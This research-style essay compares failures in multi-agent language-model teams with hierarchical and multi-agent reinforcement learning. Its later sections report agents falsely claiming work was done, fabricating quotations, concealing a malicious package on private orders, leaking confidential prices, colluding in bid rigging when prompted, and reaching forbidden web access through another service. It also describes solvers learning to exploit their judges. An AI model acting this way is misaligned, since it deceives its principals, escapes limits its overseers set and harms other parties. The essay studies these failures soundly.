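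The third step applies less widely than it seems to, because a manager that doesn't need to rely on its worker to report success may still have a poor success function. One version of *SCOPE*'s success function, for example, accepted any number of birch planks.

The first step is the most vulnerable, because for many tasks nobody can write the function. It is easy to write a program that checks whether a simulated cup is touching a simulated table, but much harder to write one that tells from camera images whether a real kitchen table is clear.

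### When a model judges success

Robotics researchers often use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to judge whether a robot has succeeded. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) had the model answer a question about a video, such as whether the robot had done what the instruction asked. This detector handled unfamiliar instructions and scenes better than purpose-built reward models did, though unfamiliar first-person videos of people remained harder. If such a detector mistakes a failure for a success, an agent that learns from it is rewarded for the failure.

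*VLAW* (2026), a project on training robot policies, used a model to detect successful runs. When asked for a plain yes or no, the model output "yes" too often, so the researchers counted a run as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced the number of false successes. However, a stricter threshold can't recover successes that the model misses, and the model had already missed 7 of 22 with the plain question.

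*SOLE-R1* (2026) describes the opposite problem. It trains robots with a video-language model as the only source of reward, and compares perceived success (the model's score) with true success. High perceived success with low true success means the robot has learned to exploit the model. In most of the tasks that the robots failed to learn, both were low. The model correctly gave failures low scores, but its scores for near misses were too low for the robots to learn from.

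*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) measures how a faulty detector affects a finished system. The Google DeepMind group used a simulated two-armed robot, in which a Gemini planner sends short commands to a second model that moves the arms. The paper treats each command as an option, and in one version a success detector serves as the termination condition. The detector is also a vision-language model, and it gets extra information from the simulator, such as which objects are touching.

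With the detector, the robot completed 57.4% of tasks that needed several commands in sequence, compared with 52.4% when the planner took back control every eight seconds. On tasks with indirect instructions, such as putting the sourest fruit in the bowl, the figures were 80.9% and 72.6%. Each figure is an average over 1,000 trials.

The researchers then corrupted the detector's answers with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%, adding either false successes or missed ones. At 10%, the errors did no harm. At higher rates, false successes damaged performance severely, while missed successes did moderate damage. Hu and colleagues suggest that a false success makes the planner move on to the next command too soon.

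Repeated checking makes this difference larger. Suppose the detector checks five times while the robot is still reaching for a cup. If each check has a 30% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A missed success matters much less because the detector soon checks again. If each check has a 30% chance of missing a success, the chance of three misses in a row is only 0.3³, or 2.7%. Hu and colleagues warn that a real detector's errors may not be independent, as these calculations assume. A bad camera angle could make it miss the same success many times, and the command would keep running.

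This is close to incorrect verification in a language-model team. In both, a model's judgement replaces a function of the state, the system acts as if a failed step had succeeded, and a more accurate judge would help. But Hu and colleagues didn't train their planner by reinforcement learning, so their system has the structure of an option-based agent without the learning. The planner also gets a new camera image before each command, so it may notice that the cup is still on the table, which an orchestrator that has only a subagent's report can't do.

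Incorrect verification by a model judge therefore has a provisional counterpart in reinforcement learning with learned success signals. This counterpart isn't specific to HRL, because an agent without a hierarchy can also learn from a faulty detector. Part of the original argument still holds, because the model that moves the robot's arms doesn't report on its own work. The planner relies on the detector instead.

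### The chess program that compiled

Cemri and colleagues' main example of incomplete verification is a chess program written by ChatDev. The program compiled and passed the team's review phases, but no agent had tested it against the rules of chess, and it was unusable. They label a second chess example, from MetaGPT, as incorrect verification. The two modes are hard to tell apart, since a test that covers too little is incomplete and also misses the error.

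If the only test of the chess program is whether it compiles, it has the same problem as the subgoal "birch planks". In both cases the success function omits a requirement, and the remedy is to add it, for example by testing whether the chess program rejects illegal moves. A fixed check that tests too little therefore has a counterpart in HRL, at least provisionally.

But ChatDev's agents also choose what to check. A reviewer that knows the rules of chess could have tried an illegal move without more information from the user. No part of a standard HRL agent decides how thoroughly to examine a result, so HRL has no counterpart to this half of the failure.

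Cemri and colleagues also found both verification modes in many successful runs, which is unsurprising because a program can be correct even if nobody tests it. The labels therefore mark risks that teams took, only some of which led to failure.

### Attempts to repair the checks

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair ChatDev and AG2 in two ways, by writing better prompts and by redesigning each team. HumanEval, in the table, is OpenAI's set of short programming problems.

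| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 mathematics problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, the same problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

On the 32 programming tasks, the three versions of ChatDev solved 8, 11 and 13. The rise from 8 to 13 is the largest in the table, but its cause is unclear. In the main text, Cemri and colleagues attribute this 15.6-percentage-point gain to an added step that checks the program against the task's high-level aims. The appendix describes a different change. ChatDev's phases originally ran once in a fixed order, but the new design repeats them until the chief technology officer agent confirms that the program satisfies all the reviews, or until a maximum number of rounds. If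 the appendix is right, the gain could come from extra rounds of programming or a later stopping point as well as from better checking.

The sample is also small. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no real effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. In the most favourable case, the new design solved the same eight tasks as the original plus five more, and a standard paired test would give a p-value of 2 × (½)⁵, or about 0.06. For the better prompts, with three extra tasks, it would be 0.25. The gains on HumanEval are smaller still.

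AG2's new design has three agents: one solves the problem by reasoning, one writes and runs code, and a verifier reviews their answers. Only the verifier can end the conversation. With GPT-4, this design scored 0.75 points higher than the original, but the p-value was 0.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With GPT-4o, the p-value was 0.03 for both the new design and the better prompt.

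Each version of AG2 ran six times. If the test compared the runs in pairs, the lowest p-value it could give is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 0.03, so the changed version must have scored higher in all six pairs. All the runs used the same 200 problems, so this shows a repeatable gain on those problems but doesn't guarantee one on others.

A separate verifier did no better than the improved prompt with either model. That prompt also told the assistant to verify its solution, so the results aren't evidence against checking itself, but they suggest that a verifier agent adds little beyond a clear instruction to check.

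### Checking every step

If checking only the final result is too late, a team could check each step before building on it. *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on six agent-team designs. At each step, the software generated three possible continuations, a verifier picked one, and the team continued from it. The verifier chose either after each agent's turn or after each full round of work.

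The researchers compared three kinds of verifier. A judge is a language model that reads and ranks the candidates. A reward model scores a finished answer. A process reward model scores an unfinished attempt by how likely it is to lead to a correct answer, which makes it a learned estimate of the value V(s). They tested the verifiers on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on part of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require looking things up.

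Each kind of verifier was compared with no verification 36 times, across six teams, three tests and two places to check. The average score was higher with the judge in 29 comparisons, with the reward model in 22 and with the process reward model in only 16. Some of the losses were large. When the process reward model chose after each turn, one team's score on the 2025 problems fell from 35.6% to 20.0%.

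Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that checking intermediate steps doesn't consistently improve results. That is fair for verifiers in general but slightly understates the judge's results. Averaged over the six teams, a judge that chose after every turn raised scores from 66.3% to 74.1% on the 2024 AIME problems, from 55.9% to 58.8% on the 2025 problems and from 18.8% to 22.5% on GAIA. However, the results varied a lot between repetitions, and each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three percentage points. The teams also had to generate every step three times.

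The process reward model's weak results make sense when compared with HRL, where a manager learns its values from the results of its own workers. This model learned from mathematical solutions written by single models, but Venkataramani and colleagues applied it to conversations between several agents. A version trained on the teams' own traces might do better, but they didn't test one.

Selection is also limited because a verifier can't pick a correct answer if none of the candidates is correct. If each of three independent candidates has a 50% chance of being right, a perfect verifier would find a correct answer 87.5% of the time. If each has a 2% chance, it would find one only about 6% of the time. This matches what the researchers found when they ran each mathematics problem three times. Verification mostly helped a team solve every time the problems it had previously solved once or twice,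 and rarely led to reliable solutions for problems the team had failed all three times. Venkataramani and colleagues say in their conference slides that verification improves stability more than capability.

Giving the judge more of the history didn't reliably help either. A judge that saw only the current step did about as well as one that saw the full history. For the teams with the longest histories, a summary worked better than the full text. A longer history may contain the fact needed to spot an error, but it also contains more irrelevant text.

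### Judges that share the solver's mistakes

In most of these experiments, GPT-5-mini was both the solver and the judge, so it may miss the same errors as a judge that it makes as a solver. Suppose a solver is wrong on 20% of problems. A judge that misses 10% of the wrong answers lets through errors on 2% of all problems. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the solver and misses 80% of the wrong answers, that rises to 16% with the same solver.

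Venkataramani and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a model prefers its own reasoning, but their results can't show how much this matters. FARE-20B, a model trained specifically as a judge, did slightly better than GPT-5-mini on the mathematics problems (74.9% against 74.1% for 2024, and 60.5% against 58.8% for 2025) and about the same on GAIA. Its lead could come from that training, from being a different model, or from chance. The older GPT-4o-mini was only one to three points behind GPT-5-mini as a judge, which suggests that checking these steps takes less ability than producing them.

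Training makes the problem worse. If a judge approves 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, correct answers earn more reward on average, and the solver learns to produce them. But the solver may also find a kind of wrong answer that the judge usually accepts. As it produces more of these, the judge approves a larger share of wrong answers. If that share also reaches 95%, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, and training no longer favors correct ones.

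Zhang calls this verifier collusion and describes it in a judge and solver from the same model family that drift together. Despite the name, it requires no agreement between the models. It can happen even when the judge is frozen, because training alone is enough to move the solver towards the judge's mistakes. Zhang's description comes from a survey rather than an experiment.

Most of the remedies Zhang found test judges on separate benchmarks, which detects the problem but doesn't fix it. One, CriticLean, goes further by training the judge on results from Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, so the judge learns from something other than another model's opinion. *SOLE-R1*'s comparison of perceived and true success would also detect the drift, if somebody can measure true success on at least a sample of tasks.

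A solver can learn to exploit its judge, just as a robot can learn to exploit a reward model. This failure happens during training and affects reinforcement learning in general. In a frozen team, the solver and judge can't drift together because neither is learning, but they can still share the blind spots they started with.

### Claims from other agents

Shekkizhar and colleagues studied scenarios in which each agent, unlike a judge whose job is to check, has to decide for itself whether to check what the others tell it. They found no trace in which an agent fetched a document again or went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, a failure mode they call "no re-check". Agents did sometimes repeat a calculation, as when a buyer's agent reworked the figures in an agreement before filing it.

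This result is striking across more than 2,500 runs, but it has limits. Software and analysis agents did much of the tagging and could have missed a rare re-check. Many claims also concerned private files that the receiving agent couldn't open, though it could have asked for an exact quotation.

In one run of the World Cup scenario, no agent could reach the web. An analyst tried to open a page, failed, and advised the lead agent not to guess the winner. The lead replied that two agents had checked independently and reached the same conclusion. They were right, but each had tested only its own connection. When another member of the team does have access and wrongly reports that it doesn't, the agents agree in the same way and none of them tries again.

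The opposite case is "filing on unchecked corroboration". In another run, two agents sent the coordinator quotations from news reports. The coordinator filed the answer without opening any of the reports, citing "four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". The answer was correct and the run got full marks, so the outcome score didn't reflect the risk.

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a team becomes only as reliable as its least reliable member. A team can be even less reliable than that member when a result depends on claims from several agents, because small error rates compound, as they do over a worker's sequence of subgoals in hierarchical reinforcement learning.

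Agents also noticed contradictions and then did little about them, a failure listed in the taxonomy as "detection without consequence". In a dispute over a $428 order, the buyer and seller gave an escrow agent different tracking numbers. The agent noticed and refused to pay the seller, but it also refused to refund the buyer, because the seller had assured it that the delivery postcode matched the order. The seller's filed record contained a different postcode, which entitled the buyer to a refund under the rules.

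In another scenario, a shopping agent wanted eight tents, and the merchant's agent told it that only two were left, although the warehouse had 40. The shopping agent pointed out that this conflicted with the warehouse's public shipping board and asked for the stock figures. The merchant's agent refused, and the shopping agent gave up on the purchase.

A third case is less clear. During a simulated cyberattack, an analyst agent had evidence that one computer was compromised and told the lead agent that it had isolated the wrong one. The lead refused to change its decision. In its own record, the analyst then listed the wrong computer as the isolated one but named the right one in the accompanying text. Shekkizhar and colleagues count this as a failure to act on a contradiction. But if that entry was meant to record what the lead had done, it was accurate, and the analyst may have had no authority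 to do more.

In the remaining mode, "undrawn conclusion", an agent has all the facts but never puts them together. One seller's agent accepted a first offer of $17,400 because it was above the minimum of $16,000. Its files listed another contract term that would have earned the seller more, but the agent never connected that term to the offer in its messages.

An HRL manager's observations feed directly into its estimates Q(s, o), which determine its choice, so there is no separate step between observing and acting. A language-model agent, however, can write that two records conflict and then choose its next action as if there were no conflict. This resembles MAST's reasoning–action mismatch more than any failure of an HRL manager.

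Unchecked claims and ignored contradictions therefore have no match in HRL (verdict: *none*). Multi-agent reinforcement learning is more likely to offer one, since its agents can also receive messages that they can't confirm. A match would require evidence that these agents learn how far to trust one another, and that the same training helps language models.

Agent teams can sometimes avoid the problem as HRL does, by having software decide whether a task succeeded. HRL software computes this from the state, and a team's software can compute it from the files themselves. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents' claims verified only by checks built into the protocol, such as an automatic comparison that rejected a result because it differed from the expected values by as much as 13.76. In the escrow dispute, one line of code comparing the postcode in the seller's record with the one on the order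 would have triggered the refund. No such test exists for a legal memorandum, so somebody still has to read it and check its sources.

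## Agents that sway, mislead or work against one another

Three robots study a photograph and discuss whether the box under the table is the parcel. One reads the blue label and says it is, but the other two disagree, and in the next round the first robot changes its answer. Another robot writes that it will take the box to the front door, then drives to the back. A courier company's robot, which has orders to hide that the company dented the parcel, tells the caretaker's robot that the sender packed it badly. These are three different failures, though a hurried annotator might label them all poor communication. The first robot gave up a right answer because the others disagreed, the second didn't follow its stated plan, and the third served the courier company when it should not have.

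None of these failures seems possible in HRL. Its manager and workers don't argue, workers give no reasons, and every level works toward the same designer's objective. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a harder test of whether the failures are new, because its agents can have separate and conflicting rewards.

### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks this way for *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, October's largest study of the subject. Most teams had three, five or seven agents. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from a three-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-OSS-120B. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and general knowledge. Outside programming,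 most debates ended when the agents agreed, or a moderator picked an answer if they still disagreed after five rounds. Of the 3,543 tasks that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 had gone beyond one round, and the researchers built their catalogue of failures from those.

They fixed six broad categories in advance. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, then summarised each failed debate and proposed three to eight tags, with evidence for each. Software merged near-duplicate tags, grouped tags that fitted no category to look for missing ones, and split categories that had grown too large. A debate could receive several labels.

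To check the result, three people read each of 200 failed debates and described the errors in their own words before seeing the catalogue. Its detailed categories covered 93.4% of the errors they described. When the annotators then used those categories, the overlap between their labels (labels shared divided by labels used by either person) was 0.73. The software scored 0.84 out of 1 against the labels they finally agreed on.

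For contrast, the researchers had a model look for errors in 500 successful debates.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or understanding the task | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching a consensus or decision | 51% | 93% |
| Recovering from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

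The last two rows are subcategories of the broader ones. In premature consensus, agents settle on an answer because others share it, without checking it. In persistent wrong framing, they keep a mistaken interpretation after someone has offered a correction or another reading. Because 91% of the successful debates also contained errors, Pitre and colleagues conclude that failed debates differ from successful ones in whether the agents recover from mistakes.

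Part of this contrast comes from the method. A group that keeps a wrong interpretation to the end will seldom give the right answer, so that label was bound to be rare among successes. Also, the model that labelled the failures was told that they were failures and had to explain them, while the one that labelled the successes wasn't told the outcome. The researchers acknowledge this difference and interpret only large gaps.

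Another of their experiments casts doubt on one of the large gaps. They took 152 questions, each with one debate that ended correctly and one that ended wrongly, and had a model label all 304 debates without access to the outcomes. It labelled 134 of them as showing premature consensus, split almost evenly between right and wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because the labelling model was different and matching the questions removes the effect of difficulty. Still, premature consensus seems to be a poor explanation of why a debate fails. The experiment did not cover persistent wrong framing, so it did not test the gap between 60% and 8%.

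### Correct answers that lose the vote

Groups abandoned a correct first-round majority in only 3.6% of debates, while they replaced a wrong majority with a right answer in 20.7%. Debates on ethics were the exception, as groups abandoned a correct majority in 12.3% of them and corrected a wrong one in 3.3%.

Correct minorities did much worse, especially in large teams. With three agents, a correct minority prevailed in 7.9% of debates and lost in 11.4%, a success rate of about 41%. With seven agents, it prevailed in 2.5% and lost in 17.7%, a success rate of about 12%. Some decline is natural, because a lone agent has more agents to convince in a larger team. These figures don't show how many agents changed position, because a moderator could have overruled an agent that never did.

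Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Simple majority voting may show one reason. If each agent is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote among three is right 65% of the time and a vote among seven 71%. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35% and 29%. Adding voters helps only when each is right more than half the time, and it helps less if they copy each other or tend to make the same mistakes.

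Retrieval, which lets agents look up documents, helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Many of these teams had evidently been arguing about facts that none of their agents knew. Assigning roles made no detectable difference, and adding a supervisor reduced wavering between answers but not failures overall.

An agent's stated confidence was a poor reason for other agents to defer to it. Between the first round and the last, confidence rose by 10.5 points out of 100, to an average of 89, in debates that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a correct one.

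HRL has no counterpart to a group of debating agents getting stuck on a wrong interpretation, so the verdict is *none*. No part of an HRL agent changes its choice because another part has argued for something else or because most of the others disagree. A robot can also stick with a bad option because it is committed to finishing it, and interruption removes that commitment. Debaters choose again in every round, so a commitment of that kind isn't what keeps them on the wrong interpretation. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents can learn whose messages to heed, but nobody has shown that this training would stop language models from deferring to a wrong majority.

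### Plans that don't match actions

Reasoning–action mismatch (MAST mode 2.6) accounts for 13.2% of the labels in Cemri and colleagues' dataset, more than any other mode except step repetition. It also occurs in agents working alone, so persuasion by other agents can't explain every case.

The nearest thing in HRL is a worker that ignores its goal. Vezhnevets and colleagues designed FeUdal Networks to prevent this. The network adds up the manager's recent goals, g, and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix A to get a short list of numbers,

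w = A Σg.

The worker scores each possible action by combining its own view of the game with w = A Σg, where A is learned and Σg is the sum of the manager's goals. Many networks would also add a learned constant b to w. Training could then shrink A to zero, and the worker would act on b whatever goals the manager set. Without b, the worker can't play well while ignoring its goals, because shrinking A to zero also makes w zero, so every action gets the same score and the worker moves at random.

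A goal can influence a worker without the worker obeying it, so the design also needs the internal reward. This reward is close to 1 when the worker moves in the ordered direction, 0 when it moves at right angles and −1 when it moves the opposite way. The worker maximises the game's reward plus α times the internal reward. Suppose ignoring an order earns 1 from the game and 0 internally, while obeying earns 0.7 and 0.9. The worker then gets a higher total by disobeying when 1 > 0.7 + 0.9α, which is when α is below one third.

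Vezhnevets and colleagues also tested how goals affected the worker's behavior in Seaquest, a submarine game. They gave the worker one random goal, kept it fixed throughout, and recorded where the submarine went. With different goals, it went to different parts of the screen. Researchers could test a language model similarly by editing its written plan, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether its next action changes.

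When a written plan works as a subgoal, as in the language-model agents that Peng and colleagues trained, ignoring it has the same outcome as when a FeUdal worker ignores its goal, but the cause is different. The worker ignores its goal because its network or reward allows it to. A frozen language model has no internal reward for following its plan, and a developer who can change only the prompt can't redesign the network. Training an agent to act on its written subgoals would make the two cases more alike.

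A language-model agent's reasoning can also serve as an explanation for others to read, and the agent's actions can contradict it. This failure has no counterpart in a FeUdal worker, which can fail to follow its manager's goals but never explains its actions.

### Claims of work never done

Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term "asserted capability" for a failure mode in which agents claim to have done something they didn't do. In one contract negotiation, a specialist reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval record where one should have been. In the World Cup scenario, an analyst presented text as exact quotations, though a model had generated it from a web search. When a colleague objected, the analyst admitted reconstructing the wording and citing a web address that wasn't in the results.

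The researchers checked claims by hand when the container records seemed not to support them, because a gap in those records can make an honest claim look invented. A team could also compare claims with records as a safeguard, using software to attach the relevant tool calls to each report. Agents can also report failures honestly. One agent updating a company's stock system told its coordinator that the system had cancelled the order, explained why, and asked before attempting a repair.

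In standard HRL, a worker's claim would have no effect, because software determines success from the state. These false claims therefore get the verdict *none*.

### Private orders

In a software-release scenario, a security agent had to find out whether an update contained a malicious package. It asked the release agent to check the file listing every component and answer yes or no. The release agent had private orders to cover up the problem and declined to say. The security agent filed a decision to block the release, the release agent filed one to ship it, and the run scored 0.88 out of 1. Shekkizhar and colleagues call this "instruction over evidence". In another case, an agent received proof of which computer an attacker had used but recorded a decoy computer instead.

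*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a subtler version, in which models with a business mandate identified the same risks as models without one but gave reasons to dismiss them. Their danger ratings also shifted. This happened even when the mandate included a warning that missing a genuine risk would be costly.

Dayan and Hinton's feudal workers also carry out bad orders, because under reward hiding they earn reward for obeying, whatever the result. But a feudal manager that gives a bad order loses reward and learns to give better ones. A principal who orders a cover-up wants it to succeed, so its success gives the principal no reason to change the order. This failure is therefore the *same outcome from another cause*. The practical repair is to enforce the security agent's decision, for example with software that prevents anything the agent has blocked from shipping.

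The release agent also kept evidence from a colleague, and for this there is a much better match in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team of simulated robots to cooperate by sending one another lists of numbers. They then replaced one robot with a selfish one, froze the rest, and trained the newcomer on its own reward alone. Its update was

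E[Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ) Aₙ],

where Aₙ is how much better than expected the selfish robot did, and πⱼ(aⱼ) is the probability that robot j takes the action it took. The sum runs over the whole team, but the update changes only the selfish robot's weights. These weights include the ones that write its messages, so it learns to send messages that make its teammates act to its advantage.

The selfish robot did significantly better than the cooperative team. It was designed only to disregard the others' rewards, not to harm anyone. The robots began sending false messages when they competed for something limited. For example, if robots earn a reward for each room they are first to search, one gains by reporting that it has already searched a room it hasn't entered.

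Teammates that kept training learned to counteract the false messages. A frozen language-model team can't learn this way, but *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposes a defence that works after training. Each agent models its neighbours from their past actions and uses the model to protect itself against misleading messages. Comparing a language-model agent's claims with its recorded actions is much the same idea.

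When a language-model agent with private orders conceals information, the only counterpart, a provisional one, is in multi-agent reinforcement learning. The same is true of the incident commander who withheld the decisive log entry. A conflict of interest drives the behaviour in both kinds of system, but the robot learned through training that deception was beneficial, whereas the language-model agents were instructed to conceal.

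### A settlement that passed every check

An agent can also fail its principal by revealing confidential information. In the $24,000 dispute over service credits, the supplier's agent refused to pay for one incident and justified this by disclosing a confidential finding that the client's own traffic had caused the problem. The settlement still passed all ten outcome checks, none of which covered confidentiality. They tested, for example, whether the credit was within the permitted limits and whether the contract had a new uptime clause.

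A separate judge of conduct gave the supplier's agent 4 out of 10 for disclosure. Higher scores seem to mean worse conduct, so the 4 would indicate a moderate leak. In a lease negotiation, a seller's agent scored 9 after telling the buyer's agent its lowest acceptable price, $350,000, which its instructions expressly forbade. On a similar scale for collusion, buyers that colluded scored 9 and those that refused scored 1.

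The seller's agent revealed its price while confirming terms both sides had already agreed on, so it gained nothing from the leak. Agents often paste a whole record when one fact would do. For example, one marketing agent sent a colleague a private record key along with the consent details the colleague needed.

HRL has no counterpart to such leaks, because a manager and worker with one designer have no information to hide from each other. Agents with separate rewards could learn to keep information confidential if leaks cost them money. But training on the outcome of the $24,000 case would not teach this, because the supplier's agent got a perfect result despite the leak.

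### Collusion without an agreement

Reinforcement-learning agents can learn to keep prices high without any instruction to do so and without exchanging messages. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of simulated sellers. Each seller chose among 15 prices and saw only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. They measured the result with the index

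(average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing only its own price, was 1.473, and the monopoly price was 1.925. The index averaged 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found that agents based on neural networks also charged more than the competitive price.

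The best-known explanation comes from Calvano and colleagues, who introduced this simulation in 2020. When they forced one seller to cut its price for a round, the other cut its price too, and then both prices rose again. They interpreted the second seller's cut as punishment. If undercutting brings retaliation, neither seller has a reason to try it, so prices stay high.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same pattern in nearly all their pairs, then tested the sellers further with learning switched off. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other seller also cut its price after a forced price increase. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so the sellers would return there after any disturbance. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as the punishment theory predicts. But the most profitable plan against the other seller's fixed behaviour,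 which could involve many price changes, raised profit by 17.5% on average.

The sellers had stopped experimenting before they found such plans. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a theoretical account of how prices stay fixed in this way once experimentation ends. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) notes that many economists call high prices collusion only when threats are involved, so by that standard these sellers may not have colluded.

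In Shekkizhar and colleagues' vehicle markets, none of the language-model buyers colluded unless their prompts encouraged it. With such prompts, some models colluded in almost every market. A buyer in Codex and one in Cursor agreed which of them would hold back its offers so that they didn't bid each other up. Buyers running Claude Opus and Sonnet refused, and the Opus buyer called the plan bid rigging.

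In a further test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen sellers from different training runs, and the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The high prices had depended on two particular sellers having learned together. The language-model buyers had no shared training, and a model's tendency to collude carried over from one market to another. Splitting up a pair would therefore do little good if the new partner also had a prompt that encouraged collusion and a model that would follow it. Compared with learned price collusion, instructed collusion is the *same outcome from another cause*, and its remedies are to change the prompt or use a model that refuses.

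### Reaching too far and acting too late

The two remaining conduct failures that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe concern the limits of an agent's authority. In "environment probing", an agent that can't reach its goal by permitted means looks for another way. In one run where no agent was supposed to have web access, one got the answer through a service provided for another purpose, and the team received full marks.

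Any reinforcement learner may take a forbidden route if the route earns reward and the designer has neither blocked nor penalised it, even without a hierarchy or a second agent. The failure therefore tentatively matches one in reinforcement learning generally, and in both cases the environment can enforce the prohibition. It is less clear why a language model whose weights are frozen takes such routes, since it receives no reward during the run. Earlier training that rewarded finished tasks may have taught it to do so.

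In a "temporal-validity failure", an agent acts on an approval that has lapsed or a policy that isn't in force at the time. An HRL designer could allow an option to start only with a valid approval and end it when the approval expires. Software for a language-model team could check the approval just before any action that the team can't undo, much as Heng's version check caught an outdated account figure. A missing check of this kind has a provisional *counterpart* in HRL. HRL doesn't address who may grant or withdraw approval, because its managers never need permission.

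### What mixed motives leave unexplained

Conflict between agents already occurs in reinforcement learning, where learners with separate rewards mislead their teammates and keep prices high. The selfish robot benefited from its false messages, but the specialist that wrote "Approved and filed" misled its own lead with no obvious benefit to itself or its principal. Studies of agents that learn to deceive for their own benefit therefore don't explain the specialist's false claim.

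Duties written in prose are also new with language-model agents. In mixed-motive reinforcement learning, an agent's interest is its reward, and it has no other obligations unless the designer builds them in. A language-model agent may be told to keep a minimum price secret or to keep evidence of an attack secret. Only the first order is legitimate, and the agent has to tell the two apart using what it learned in training about business and law, as the Opus buyer did when it recognised bid rigging.

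A designer can sometimes avoid relying on that judgement. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' sealed-bid auctions, the rules gave the item to the highest authorised bid, regardless of what the bidders had told one another. Deceptive buyers lost to honest ones that bid their full value.
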